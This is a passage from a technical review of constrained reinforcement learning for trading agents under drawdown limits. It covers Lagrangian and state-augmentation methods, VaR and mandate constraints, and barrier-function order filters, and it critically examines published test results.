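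Mukhopadhyay and colleagues instead use each update to work on either reward or the peak constraint, whichever is further from its target on a chosen scale. They prove that the best solution to this modified problem exceeds the limit by at most a chosen tolerance. They also train the policy against perturbed versions of the environment.

Neural networks can also introduce a gap, because a network of fixed size cannot represent every policy. *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) notes that the usual equality does not hold in general for such policies. Lee and colleagues show that, for their problem, the gap is small if the network can closely approximate any policy. The gap is therefore a smaller concern than the lack of memory, which a larger network cannot fix.

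### A budget of zero

A hard limit allows no breaches, so in a CMDP it becomes a budget of zero on a cost that cannot be negative. Most of the theory depends on Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy whose expected cost is strictly below the budget. Policy A meets this condition by 5 percentage points when the budget is 5 per cent, but no policy can meet it when the budget is zero, because even an account held entirely in cash has a cost of exactly zero.

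The slack matters because it limits how high the price has to go. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) gives the bound

$$\lambda^{*}\le\frac{\text{best return within the budget}-\text{return of the policy with slack}}{\text{slack}}.$$

In the two-policy example, this bound is (5.5 − 4)/5 = 0.3, which equals the multiplier found earlier. When the slack is zero, the bound gives no information, but there is not necessarily a duality gap. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) proves that in its setting the primal and dual values agree without Slater's condition, which it uses only to bound the multiplier. Without slack, however, the multiplier at which the values agree may be infinite.

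Suppose that for every small *p* > 0, some policy with a breach probability of *p* percent earns √*p* points more than A. With a penalty of λ points per percentage point of breach probability, its net advantage is √*p* − λ*p*, which is positive whenever *p* is below 1/λ². Training therefore always produces a policy with some chance of a breach. At λ = 10 that chance is 0.0025%, and a larger penalty reduces it but never to zero.

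A problem with finitely many states and actions always has a finite multiplier if some policy meets the budget, because the problem can be written as a linear programme. The multiplier may still be very large. If a third policy earned 10 per cent and breached once in a million years, the multiplier would have to exceed 60,000 for training to favour A. The training data would also have to include a breach, and a batch of a few thousand simulated years would almost certainly not contain one.

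A zero budget also causes a problem for the update rule. Estimated cost can never be negative, so the multiplier can never fall, and one unlucky batch raises it permanently. Moghimi and Ávila Pires compare average excess cost with a small positive tolerance instead of zero. This allows the multiplier to fall, but the constraint is then no longer a hard limit.

A trader who learns from market history has only a fixed set of records. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) proves that in this setting no method can guarantee zero violation in general when Slater's condition fails. To guarantee it in that case, a trader needs knowledge from outside the data, such as the worst return that the cushion rule assumes.

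### Putting the remaining budget in the state

Some methods use no multiplier and aim for constraints that hold almost surely, meaning with probability one. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds the remaining safety budget to the state and imposes an infinite penalty once the budget runs out. The policy can then act more carefully as the budget shrinks. Costs in this method only accumulate, while a drawdown can recover, so the natural equivalent for a trading account is the cushion, with the penalty applied when it turns negative.

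They prove that if the best policy for this modified problem has a finite expected cost, it satisfies the constraint with probability one and is the best policy that does. This follows because any positive probability of an infinite penalty would make the expected cost infinite. Training needs a finite penalty. As that penalty grows, the best achievable value approaches that of the infinite case if costs are bounded, the set of actions is closed and bounded, and the environment responds smoothly to actions.

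With a finite penalty, training again trades breaches against returns. In the two-policy example, a penalty of 20 points of return per breach would still favor B, which would score 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 6 against A's 4. Training would choose A only if the penalty were above 30. Very large penalties cause numerical problems. In a double-pendulum task, Sootla and colleagues found that raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced violations, but some returned at 10,000 and 100,000. In a harder robot task, a few test episodes with their method still broke the limit, while Lagrangian training and CPO broke it regularly.

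Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, instead use the extra state to track the running total of violations. The penalty for a further violation grows with that total, up to a cap. They prove that the total over *T* steps grows at most roughly in proportion to √*T*, so the average per step shrinks towards zero. The proof requires finitely many states and actions and a known amount of slack. Later caution can also cancel earlier violations in the total, which is reasonable for a power budget but not for a managed account, where an earlier violation may already have driven the client away.

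A constraint that holds with probability one is guaranteed only in the training environment. If that environment replays a fixed set of past returns, the constraint protects against the worst of those returns but not against anything worse. According to *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026), requiring a constraint to hold at every step with probability one is often equivalent to restricting the policy to a set of safe actions for each state and time. For drawdown, Hsieh's cushion condition describes that set exactly, and a trader can apply it without training a policy.

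### The case for training

The method's main attraction is that it can account for how likely losses are. A worst-case rule treats a loss that might occur once a century the same as one that occurs every month. Any policy that never breaches the drawdown limit also satisfies a 5 per cent limit on the probability of a breach. Under the same model of returns, the best policy for the 5 per cent limit therefore earns at least as much as the best policy that never breaches, and usually more.

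The difference can be large. Suppose share returns follow a normal distribution with volatility of 20 per cent a year and no trend. An account that always keeps 24 per cent in shares then has roughly a 5 per cent chance of a drawdown above 10 per cent within a year, measured on daily values. An investor who must stay within that 10 per cent limit even if the shares become worthless can hold only 10 per cent in shares at a new high, and less after any fall. But the 24 per cent figure depends heavily on the model. If volatility doubles, the same account breaches the limit in about one year out of two.

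*Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of the trade-off. An agent chooses between two routes that each earn 8 at a cost of 5 and a third that earns 3 at a cost of 3, with a cost limit of 4. A hard constraint allows only the third route, which earns 3. Lagrangian training on expected cost, with each route chosen at least a tenth of the time, earns 4. A policy whose expected cost is exactly 4 could take the first two routes half the time and earn 5.5, but in both cases all of the extra reward comes from episodes that break the limit.

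A policy trained in a CMDP can also learn to plan ahead. The cushion condition rules out trades that could cause a breach at the next step, but it does not determine how much of the cushion to risk. Because a CMDP counts reward and cost over the whole episode, a policy can learn to take a smaller position than the cushion allows after a loss, so that it does not get stuck near the floor and miss the recovery. If its inputs include signs of an approaching volatile period, it can reduce positions before the losses begin. Hsieh's dynamic programming also plans ahead, but it needs an explicit model of returns, while a CMDP policy can be trained from episodes alone.

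The limit can be an input to the policy. Sootla and colleagues trained agents over a range of budgets and then changed the budget without retraining, as did Moghimi and Ávila Pires. A manager could use this to see how much return they would give up each time they tightened the limit.

A probability limit also does not require bounded losses. Cordiano and colleagues show that such a limit can be met over an infinite horizon even if shocks can be arbitrarily large, provided the chance of a first violation falls toward zero fast enough. They also prove that their multiplier method converges to a single policy that is optimal and within the limit, so no mixture of policies is needed. Their proof assumes a known model of the system and a fixed distribution of shocks.

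The amount of experience needed is, in one sense, encouraging. Liu and colleagues consider a problem with *S* states, *A* actions and *H* steps per episode. To come within ε of the best reward, and exceed the budget by at most ε, their method needs a number of episodes of order

$$\frac{S A H^{3}}{\varepsilon^{2}},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. This matches the best possible rate for learning with no constraint at all, so the constraint adds almost nothing to the difficulty. To keep within the budget exactly, the method trains on a slightly tighter one, and the order becomes

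$$\frac{S A H^{5}}{\varepsilon^{2}\zeta^{2}},$$

where ζ is the largest slack that any policy has. Both results hold with high probability. In the second, "zero violation" means that expected cost is within the budget, so a policy with a 5 per cent budget may still breach in one year out of twenty.

The assumptions are hard for a trading account to meet. The numbers of states and actions must be finite, the budget must be above zero, and every episode must come from the same environment, with new ones available on demand. For a coarse monthly problem with 100 states, 5 actions, 12 steps and an error of 0.01, the first formula gives about 8.6 billion simulated years. With a first-breach cost, that error is one percentage point of probability. The figure covers the hardest environment of this size, and a real problem may need far fewer years, particularly since a trader already knows how positions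 and returns determine the account value. Allowing no violation of the budget multiplies the figure by *H*²/ζ², which is 57,600 if the slack ζ is 5 percentage points. For a hard limit the slack is zero, and the formula gives no finite number of episodes.

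## Portfolio agents trained with risk constraints and tested on later years

Several research teams have trained portfolio agents under explicit risk constraints and tested them on unseen data. These constraints cover estimated losses or the mix of assets, but not drawdown. Training that accounts for drawdown usually penalizes it in the reward rather than setting a limit.

### A limit on predicted Value-at-Risk

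In *Augmented Lagrangian Risk-constrained Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization*, Enkhsaikhan and Jo (2025) limit Value-at-Risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed in only a small, stated share of periods. Their agent has three neural networks. The actor chooses the portfolio weights, the critic predicts future reward, and the cost network predicts VaR from market data and the chosen weights. The agent cannot borrow or sell short, and it pays a 0.25 per cent fee on each trade.

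Let $c(s,a)$ be the predicted VaR for market state *s* and weights *a*, and let ℓ be the investor's limit. Training adjusts the actor to minimise

$$L=-Q(s,a)+\lambda\,C(s,a)+\frac{\rho}{2}\,C(s,a)^2,\qquad C(s,a)=\max\{0,\;c(s,a)-\ell\},$$

where *Q* is the critic's prediction and λ is the Lagrange multiplier. The squared term makes this an augmented Lagrangian. An ordinary Lagrangian charges the same price λ for every unit of excess risk, but here the price is λ + ρ*C*, which rises with the excess. If λ is 1 and ρ is 100, the price is 1 at the limit and 3 when predicted VaR is two percentage points above it.

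Because *C* is never negative, days with low predicted risk cannot offset days with high predicted risk, so the constraint is stricter than a budget on average cost. It also means λ can only rise during training, as it does with a budget of zero.

| Agent | Violations in testing | Average annual return (%) | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, trained for return | 154 | 40.3 | 0.285 |
| PPO, trained for the Sharpe ratio | 187 | 26.6 | 0.223 |
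| TRPO, trained for the Sharpe ratio | 93 | 26.8 | 0.389 |
| Bayesian policy gradient | 28 | 33.0 | 0.338 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0 | 35.7 | 0.337 |

DDPG, PPO and TRPO are standard training algorithms. The constrained agent builds on DDPG, so the first row is the closest comparison. Relative to that row, the constraint removed all 154 violations and lowered annual return by 4.6 percentage points.

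Zero violations means only that the cost network's predictions stayed below the limit, which is how the paper defines compliance. Those predictions may be too low, and training pushes the actor towards portfolio weights with low predicted risk, including those whose risk the network underestimates. The paper does not compare predicted VaR with the losses that followed.

Even a perfect VaR forecast allows losses above the limit. If the limit is 2 per cent and VaR is the loss that a portfolio exceeds on one day in twenty, 1,000 days may include about 50 with losses above 2 per cent, and nothing caps their size. Daily VaR also doesn't measure accumulated losses. An account that loses 1 per cent a day for twenty days never has a daily loss above 2 per cent, but its drawdown reaches 18.2 per cent.

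Enkhsaikhan and Jo also trained versions without the multiplier, without the squared term and without either. Their "performance" fell to 96, 94 and 89 per cent of the full agent's, respectively. The paper does not define performance or give violation counts for these versions, so it is unclear which term kept the agent within its limit. The two-page paper also does not name the assets, the value of the limit or the test dates, so readers cannot tell whether the test included a crash. A longer version appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Big Data* the same year.

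### A mandate on holdings

*Internalizing Investment Mandates* (Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with clearer dates. An investment mandate is an agreement between a client and a manager on what a portfolio may hold. Each day, the agent divides an account among five share funds, three bond funds and two commodity funds, all exchange-traded. It cannot hold cash.

The mandate has six rules, and their thresholds depend on the state of the market. A hidden Markov model, which infers an unobserved state from observed data, labels each day as bull, bear or crisis using only information available by that day.

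| Permitted holdings | Bull | Bear | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares (minimum and maximum) | 40–80% | 15–50% | 0–30% |
| Bonds (minimum and maximum) | 10–40% | 25–60% | 30–100% |
| Commodities (minimum) | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| Sum of squared weights (maximum) | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

The last rule limits concentration in a few funds. The mandate requires at least 40 per cent in shares in a bull market and allows at most 30 per cent in a crisis, so no fixed portfolio can satisfy it in every state.

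Training rewards the agent for return and adds a separate safety term to the loss. For each rule *r*, the slack is the distance between the portfolio and the threshold, positive if the portfolio complies. The rule's score is

$$P_r=\frac{S\bigl(50\,\min(\text{slack}_r,\,0.02)\bigr)}{S(1)},\qquad S(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

A portfolio that complies by at least two percentage points scores 1, a portfolio exactly at the threshold scores 0.68, and one that breaks the rule by five points scores 0.10. The product of the six scores, *P*(*w*), rates the whole portfolio *w*. At each step of training, the method draws eight random portfolios around the policy's choice, averages their ratings and minimises

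$$L=L_{\text{PPO}}-\lambda\log\Bigl(\tfrac18\sum_{k=1}^{8}P(w_k)\Bigr).$$

Here λ is a fixed weight, set to 0.15 in the main results, and not a multiplier that training adjusts.

Yıldız and colleagues trained the agents on data from June 2005 to December 2020 and tested them from January 2021 to May 2026. During the test, nothing corrected the agents' choices. The figures for learned agents are averages over five training runs.

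| Portfolio | Days in violation (%) | Crisis days in violation (%) | Total return (%) | Maximum drawdown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 96.2 | 100.0 | 115.7 | 32.2 |
| PPO, no constraint, sees market label | 97.9 | 98.1 | 92.2 | 29.4 |
| PPO with a penalty in the reward | 33.4 | 56.5 | 58.7 | 22.9 |
| PPO with the safety term | 4.8 | 25.2 | 39.8 | 25.4 |
| Equal weights | 7.2 | 100.0 | 69.5 | 20.2 |
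| Projection onto permitted holdings | 0.0 | 0.0 | 58.1 | 21.1 |

With the safety term, the agent reduced its holding in shares as markets worsened, from 49 per cent in bull markets to 38 per cent in bear markets and 23 per cent in crises. Without it, the agent that was given the market label held more in shares during crises (68 per cent) than in bull markets (55 per cent).

The fall from 96 to 4.8 per cent makes the task look harder than it was. An equally weighted portfolio, which needs no training, held 50 per cent in shares, 30 in bonds and 20 in commodities. That mix satisfied every bull and bear rule, so it broke the mandate only on the 97 crisis days, or 7.2 per cent of the test.

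The trained agent did worst on crisis days, when the limits mattered most. It broke the mandate on about a quarter of those days, always by holding too many shares. That share of days had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points across the five runs, so a bank that trained the agent once could have ended up with a much better or much worse one.

Yıldız and colleagues attribute about a third of the crisis violations to late detection of the change in market state. With a safety weight of 0.10, the agent broke the mandate on 25.6 per cent of days in the first three days after a switch into crisis, and on 12.4 per cent of later crisis days, but the first figure is based on only about 18 days. The delay may also lie more in the policy than in the detector, because the label that the policy reads each day also sets the thresholds, and the projection rule used that label without ever breaking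 the mandate. On the first day of a crisis, five of the six days in the policy's input still carry the old label.

The projection rule starts from equal weights and moves them into the permitted range for the day's label. It earned more than the agent with the safety term, had a smaller drawdown and never violated the mandate. Yıldız and colleagues accept that a live system needs such a run-time check, but argue that a trained agent would need fewer and smaller corrections. This is plausible because the agent's median violation was 4.6 percentage points, compared with roughly 20 for unconstrained agents. They do not report testing the trained agent and the check together.

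The comparison also lacks a Lagrangian agent. Yıldız and colleagues object that a CMDP lets a policy offset violations with higher returns, which a mandate does not allow, but their own loss also trades return against safety at a fixed rate. Raising the safety weight from 0.01 to 0.15 cut violations from 22.9 to 4.8 per cent, but most of the drop came with the first increases, and the rate levelled off near 5 per cent. A multiplier that kept rising while violations continued might have cut them further or reached the same plateau. The agent with a penalty in its reward is reported at only one penalty weight, so its 33.4 per cent may not be the best that method can do.

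Full compliance can also mean that the agent has stopped responding to the market. When Yıldız and colleagues relaxed the mandate until its bull, bear and crisis ranges overlapped widely, the agent no longer violated it on any test day. But it held almost the same portfolio throughout, and its average holding of shares varied by only one percentage point between market states.

### Holdings are known before the trade

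The mandate constrains portfolio weights, which the trader knows before placing an order. A drawdown limit also depends on the next return. If an account worth *V* has weights *w* and does not reach a new high, its next drawdown is

$$d^{+}=1-\frac{V\,(1+w\cdot x)}{V_{\max}},$$

and the returns *x* are unknown when the trader chooses *w*. Suppose the account stands at 95, its running maximum is 100 and it holds 60 per cent in shares and the rest in cash. A trader can confirm at once that this satisfies a 70 per cent cap on shares. If shares then fall by 5 per cent, the drawdown is 7.9 per cent, and if they fall by 10 per cent, it is 10.7 per cent. The same order therefore keeps or breaks a 10 per cent drawdown limit depending on what the market does next.

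Yıldız and colleagues assume that the agent's trades do not move prices, so a portfolio's compliance can be calculated directly, and training can compute exactly how a small change in weights would affect it. This is why the projection rule could reach zero violations without a forecast, and why the safety term works without a model of the market.

As with the cushion rule, turning a drawdown limit into a rule about holdings requires assuming a worst return. For the account at 95, the cap on shares would be 5.3 per cent if they could become worthless, but 44 per cent if they could not fall by more than 12 per cent in a day. Either cap could be added to the mandate as a seventh rule and adjusted as the cushion changes, provided that the agent could also hold cash.

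The VaR limit used by Enkhsaikhan and Jo is closer to a mandate than to a drawdown limit. They calculate VaR by historical simulation, which applies past returns to a portfolio's current weights. A trader could do the same calculation before each order and reject any that breached the limit, without a cost network. If the market had changed, though, the check would be a poor guide to the next loss.

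### Penalties for drawdown

Other agents from 2026 include drawdown in the reward. Such a penalty needs a coefficient, and Hu, Pesenti and Shi (2026), in *Dynamic Portfolio Optimization under CVaR Constraints*, point out that an arbitrary coefficient does not ensure that an investor stays within a given risk limit. To find the right one, their method solves the investment problem for one value, checks whether the resulting tail loss is above or below the limit, and halves the search range until the loss matches the limit. In simulated markets, the resulting strategies cut risky holdings after losses but kept or increased them after gains. The same search would in principle work for drawdown, but their limit covers only losses at the final date, so an account could fall far below its peak and still meet the limit if it recovered by then.

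The trading agents below used coefficients that no drawdown limit determined.

| Agent | Market and test period | Agent's maximum drawdown (%) | Buy-and-hold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-drawdown penalty | 30 US shares, 2019–2023 | 42.5 | 36.7 |
| Plain drawdown penalty, main run | SPY, 2020–2022 | 9.5 | 34.1 |
| Plain drawdown penalty, average of five runs | SPY, 2020–2022 | 35.5 | 34.1 |
| Plain drawdown penalty, one run | QQQ, 2020–2022 | 35.6 | 35.6 |
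| PPO-HRAP, main run | SPY, 2020–2022 | 18.5 | 34.1 |
| PPO-HRAP, average of five runs | SPY, 2020–2022 | 18.8 | 34.1 |
| PPO-HRAP, one run | QQQ, 2020–2022 | 25.6 | 35.6 |

The squared-drawdown penalty in the first row comes from *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions*. After training on data from 2013 to 2018, the agent returned 190 per cent, against 244 per cent for an equal-weight portfolio of the same shares, and its 42.5 per cent drawdown was also larger than that portfolio's. Its released files have the prefix "CPPO", which suggests a constrained version of PPO. According to the paper, the prefix is kept for compatibility with older files, and the agent does no Lagrangian constrained optimisation. Someone who saw only the files could easily mistake the drawdown for a failure of constrained training.

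A drawdown that large is unexpected because the penalty as written should have kept the agent mostly in cash. Training may not have found that policy, or the code may scale the reward differently from the formula. The agent also did not observe the account's running maximum, so it could not base its trades on how far the account was below its peak.

The other rows come from *PPO-HRAP* (Duong and Huynh, 2026). The researchers trained agents on data from 2010 to 2017, validated them on 2018 and 2019, and tested them on 2020 to 2022, which includes the Covid crash. The agents trade a single fund and cash, and they do observe their current drawdown. SPY tracks large US companies, and QQQ tracks the NASDAQ-100 index.

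With a plain drawdown penalty, the agent's drawdown in the main run was 9.5%, barely a quarter of the fund's own, but its average drawdown over five runs was slightly worse than that of buying and holding. Something other than the random seed must have differed between the main run and the five runs. The five include the main run's seed, but their standard deviation is only 3.2 percentage points, and no five values with that average and spread can include 9.5%. On QQQ, the penalised agent had exactly the same return, drawdown and turnover as buy-and-hold, so the penalty apparently had no effect there.

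The PPO-HRAP agent was much more consistent, but a fixed rule does a large part of its work. The rule sets a target exposure from recent price trends and the VIX, an index of expected volatility. The system then trades a blend of 60 per cent of the rule's target and 40 per cent of the network's choice. In a falling market with a very high VIX, the target is −80 per cent, a large bet on further falls. Even if the network chooses to be fully invested, the blend is −8 per cent:

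$$0.4\times 1+0.6\times(-0.8)=-0.08.$$

Training also penalised increases in drawdown, more heavily when the VIX was high. Duong and Huynh report no test of the rule alone, so it is unclear how much the penalty or the network added. Neither part contains a drawdown limit. In the main run, the SPY agent would have stayed within a 20 per cent limit, but the QQQ agent would not.

The same experiments included portfolio insurance with a multiple of 3 and a floor at 80 per cent of the starting value. Its maximum drawdown was 21.7 per cent on SPY and 36.1 per cent on QQQ. The floor stayed fixed when the portfolio reached new highs, whereas under a drawdown limit it would have risen.

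### No test of a drawdown budget on later data

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of a trading agent that learned under a drawdown budget in a CMDP and then ran on later market data. De Franco and colleagues trained networks with a true drawdown limit, but the reported test used simulated prices. *Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a maximum drawdown but enforces it with a run-time barrier and uses only a soft penalty in training.

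The closest test of CMDP methods on a later year, *Beyond ESG Scores* (Li, Ke and Cao, 2026), limits a portfolio's exposure to environmental, social and governance (ESG) problems instead of its drawdown. One such problem is a company's involvement in a current scandal. A separate network estimated three kinds of ESG cost from news and official documents, and the daily average of each was capped. The agents trained on 2021 and 2022 and traded 30 large US shares in 2024, with 2023 used for validation. A second experiment used 30 European shares.

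Li and colleagues report the worst single day of the test, as a multiple of the budget.

| Training method | Worst day, US | Worst day, Europe |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no ESG constraint | 2.36 | 8.69 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 1.81 | 4.73 |
| TRPO, no ESG constraint | 1.97 | 6.20 |
| CPO | 1.97 | 6.20 |

The multiplier reduced the cost on the worst day in both markets, and in the US the agent also earned more than unconstrained PPO, 31.3 per cent against 24.1. But its worst cost was still nearly twice the budget in the US and almost five times the budget in Europe. The agent could still have met its constraint, because the budget applied to the average cost. The results show how little an average budget controls the worst day, which matters more for a drawdown limit than for ESG exposure.

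CPO's European result is more troubling. CPO matched TRPO, the same kind of method without a cost constraint, on every reported measure because the step that corrects violations never activated. The average cost apparently never exceeded the budget during training, yet the cost on the worst day of 2024 was 6.2 times the budget.

The only drawdown control in this experiment was a reward penalty of 0.02 times the amount by which drawdown exceeded 5 per cent. When an account was 15 per cent below its peak, the penalty was therefore equivalent to losing 0.2 per cent of return a day. The reported ratios of return to maximum drawdown imply maximum drawdowns of around 5 per cent in the US and 8 per cent in Europe, so 2024 was a weak test of drawdown control.

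The trading rules would also have made a hard drawdown limit of 10 per cent impossible to guarantee, because every agent had to keep at least 85 per cent of the account in shares. If those shares fell by 12 per cent in a day, an account at its peak would lose at least 10.2 per cent, however the agent was trained.

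## Filtering a trading agent's orders with a drawdown barrier

A trading firm can filter an agent's orders through a shield instead of relying on what the agent learned. Engineers often build such filters from a control barrier function, a function of the state that is non-negative when the state is safe. The filter permits only actions that keep this function from falling too fast, so the system has to slow down as it nears the boundary of the safe states. *Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Orra, Choudhary and Thakur, applies the method to drawdown.

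The BRaG system learns to trade 30 shares in two stages. It first imitates a blend of five strategies (four simple trading rules and one PPO agent), weighted toward those with higher Sharpe ratios. It then trains with PPO on its own trading returns. The filter checks every order during both stages and once the system is in use.

### The check on each order

The barrier is the drawdown limit minus the current drawdown, $B=d_{\max}-d$. To see where an order might lead, the filter forecasts a poor return for each share from the last 20 trading days,

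$$\hat r_i=\mu_i-\kappa\sigma_i,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the share's average daily return, $\sigma_i$ is its standard deviation and κ is 1. The filter applies these returns to the holdings that the order would produce, subtracts the trading fee, and calculates the predicted barrier $\hat B^{+}$. The order passes if

$$\hat B^{+}-B+\alpha B\ge 0,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \hat B^{+}\ge(1-\alpha)B.$$

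The barrier's predicted value must be at least 1 − α times its current value. Orra and colleagues set α to 0.1, so the predicted value must be at least 90 per cent of the current one. If actual losses never exceeded the forecast, the barrier could shrink towards zero but never reach it.

Suppose the limit is 15 per cent, the account stands at 95 after a peak of 100, and the required share is one half. The drawdown is 5 per cent, so the barrier is 10 points and the predicted barrier must be at least 5. If the forecast return is −2 per cent, a fully invested account has a predicted value of 93.1 and a predicted barrier of 8.1 points, so it passes. If the shares fall by 12 per cent instead, the account drops to 83.6, a drawdown of 16.4 per cent, which is above the limit.

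BRaG's 90 per cent setting is stricter. Multiplying the barrier by the running maximum gives the cushion *C*, which turns the condition into

$$\text{predicted loss}\le\alpha C.$$

Hsieh's exact condition compares the worst supported loss with the whole cushion, whereas BRaG compares a forecast loss with a tenth of the cushion. An order that passes BRaG's check can therefore cause a breach only if the actual loss is more than ten times the forecast. This can happen after a calm month, when forecasts are small. The table applies BRaG's setting to the same account, with one risky asset, no fees and no borrowing.

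| Forecast return | Largest permitted holding | Drawdown after a 12% fall |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5% | 95 (the whole account) | 16.4% |
| −1% | 95 (the whole account) | 16.4% |
| −2% | 50 | 11.0% |
| −4% | 25 | 8.0% |

If returns follow a normal distribution, a share's return is more than one standard deviation below its mean on about one day in six. The forecast is more cautious for a whole portfolio, because it puts every share one standard deviation below its mean on the same day. With 30 equally volatile shares in equal amounts and correlations of 0.3, that corresponds to about 1.8 standard deviations of the portfolio's return. The forecast isn't cautious for short positions, because a low forecast return counts as a profit.

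The forecast also reacts late. After twenty flat days it is zero, and if the price then falls by 12 per cent, the forecast for the next day is only about −3.2 per cent. After another twenty trading days, the fall drops out of the window.

### The nearest permitted order

When an order *a* fails the check, the filter replaces it with the closest order that passes:

$$a^{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_{a'}\lVert a'-a\rVert^{2}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat B^{+}\ge(1-\alpha)B.$$

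This projection changes the agent's plan as little as possible, but it measures the change in shares rather than money. Suppose share A costs 100, share B costs 10, both have a forecast return of −2 per cent, and the filter has to reduce the predicted loss by 100. Selling one share of A reduces the loss by 2, and selling one share of B reduces it by 0.2. The closest permitted order sells about 50 shares of A and 5 of B, so A makes up 99 per cent of the value sold. If A's company split each share into ten, the filter would sell equal values of both, although the risk would not change. Measuring the change in money would avoid this.

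### Results in four markets

Orra and colleagues used data from 2010 to 2020 for the imitation stage and from 2021 to 2023 for further training. They then tested the agents from January 2024 to September 2025 on 30 shares in each of four markets. The figures for the two learned agents are averages over five training runs.

| Market | Maximum drawdown, BRaG (%) | Maximum drawdown, plain PPO (%) | Maximum drawdown, buy-and-hold (%) | Total return, BRaG (%) | Total return, plain PPO (%) |
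|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US (Dow) | 18.0 | 16.2 | 15.9 | 54.0 | 35.6 |
| UK (FTSE) | 11.4 | 13.5 | 17.3 | 64.2 | 32.3 |
| India (Sensex) | 15.2 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 34.1 | 21.4 |
| Taiwan | 28.4 | 26.5 | 33.8 | 106.8 | 66.5 |

The paper does not state the drawdown limit used in this test, so the results cannot show directly whether BRaG stayed within it. An appendix varies the limit from 5 to 20 per cent on the Dow, but reports only returns and Sharpe ratios, which were best at intermediate limits.

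In Taiwan, the standard deviation of maximum drawdown across runs was 2.2 percentage points. Five values with that average and spread must all be at least 24 per cent, so every run there would have broken even the loosest limit in the appendix. By the same reasoning, every run on the Dow had a maximum drawdown above 15 per cent.

If the limit in Taiwan was 20 per cent or less, poor forecasts alone are an unlikely explanation, because a breach would have required a daily loss more than ten times the forecast. It seems more likely that the limit was looser, or that on some days no available order met the condition.

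BRaG had much higher returns than plain PPO, but its drawdown was lower in only two of the four markets, and in India the difference was negligible. This is a poor test of the barrier because BRaG also had the imitation stage. Orra and colleagues give a cleaner comparison on the Dow by removing one part of BRaG at a time.

| Version | Maximum drawdown (%) | Total return (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full BRaG | 18.0 | 54.0 |
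| Without the barrier | 25.9 | 53.0 |
| Without the imitation stage | 15.8 | 33.5 |
| Plain PPO | 16.2 | 35.6 |

Removing the barrier raised maximum drawdown by almost eight percentage points and left the return nearly unchanged. This is good evidence that the barrier reduced risk in this market. But BRaG without the imitation stage, which is roughly PPO with a barrier, had a drawdown only 0.4 points below plain PPO's. The barrier apparently mattered mainly because imitation had made the agent more aggressive. The full system also uses the barrier in training, so the comparison does not separate the effect of blocking orders from the barrier's effect on what the agent learned.

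### A barrier on volatility

*Combining Reinforcement Learning and Barrier Functions for Adaptive Risk Management* (Li, Huang and Tam, 2023) uses the same kind of condition to limit a portfolio's forecast volatility. The barrier is the highest acceptable volatility minus the forecast volatility. A controller calculates the change in portfolio weights that meets the condition while giving up the least expected return, and the system applies all or part of that change.

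Under the default setting, the system applies 80 per cent of the correction unless recent returns have been poor. If the agent's order would put 90 per cent of the account in one volatile share and the controller would cut this to 40 per cent, the account ends up with 50 per cent. The final portfolio can therefore exceed the volatility limit, even though the full correction would have met it. The limit also tightens when forecast returns are low.

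The team trained agents on ten large US shares from 2015 to 2019, used 2020 for tuning, and tested them from January 2021 to October 2022, when the market fell heavily. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Version | Maximum drawdown (%) | Annual return (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 53.4 | −24.3 |
| Fixed volatility limit, full correction | 48.9 | −23.3 |
| Fixed volatility limit, partial correction | 44.4 | −18.8 |
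| Varying volatility limit, full correction | 25.6 | −6.7 |
| Varying volatility limit, partial correction | 25.8 | −6.6 |

A fixed limit with full correction lowered the average drawdown by 4.5 percentage points, which is less than the standard deviation between runs. Almost all of the improvement came from varying the limit. Because the system forecasts price changes from moving averages, varying the limit resembles a rule for reducing risk in a falling market, which suited the test period. In 2019, when the market rose, the drawdown was 22.6 per cent for the full system and 27.7 per cent for the agent alone.

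Neither version limits drawdown itself. A portfolio that loses exactly 1 per cent every day has no volatility, so a volatility barrier would never stop it. Li, Huang and Tam acknowledge that their method cannot always hold risk below a chosen level.

### A barrier with a margin for error

The proof in *Tail-Safe Hedging* (Zhang, 2025) shows what conditions a barrier must meet to provide a guarantee. The paper's system hedges options on the S&P 500 index and products linked to the VIX. Its filter finds the smallest change needed to make a proposed trade comply with rules such as those on leverage, position size and trading speed.

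The proof assumes that the actual next state differs from the predicted one by at most *w*, and that a difference of one unit changes the barrier *h* by at most *L*. The filter then requires

$$\hat h^{+}\ge(1-\alpha)h+Lw.$$

The actual barrier can be at most *Lw* below the predicted one, so it is at least (1 − α)*h* and cannot become negative.

The same step would repair BRaG's check, but only by bringing back the assumption that the forecast was supposed to replace. Suppose the forecast return is −2 per cent and the worst possible return is −12 per cent. A holding of *u* could then lose 0.10*u* more than predicted, so the margin has to be 0.10*u*, and the condition becomes

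$$C-0.02u\ge(1-\alpha)C+0.10u,\qquad\text{or}\qquad 0.12u\le\alpha C.$$

The rule no longer includes the forecast, only the assumed worst return of −12 per cent. With α = 1, it is exactly Hsieh's condition. A smaller α makes the rule more cautious, but we must still assume a worst return.

Zhang gives a drawdown guard as an example of a business rule but does not build one, and leaves proofs for such barriers to future work. The tests used only simulated markets and produced no violations of the hard constraints whenever the filter found a trade that met all of them. That result is nearly true by definition. The paper describes days without such a trade as rare but gives no count.

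### Forced liquidation

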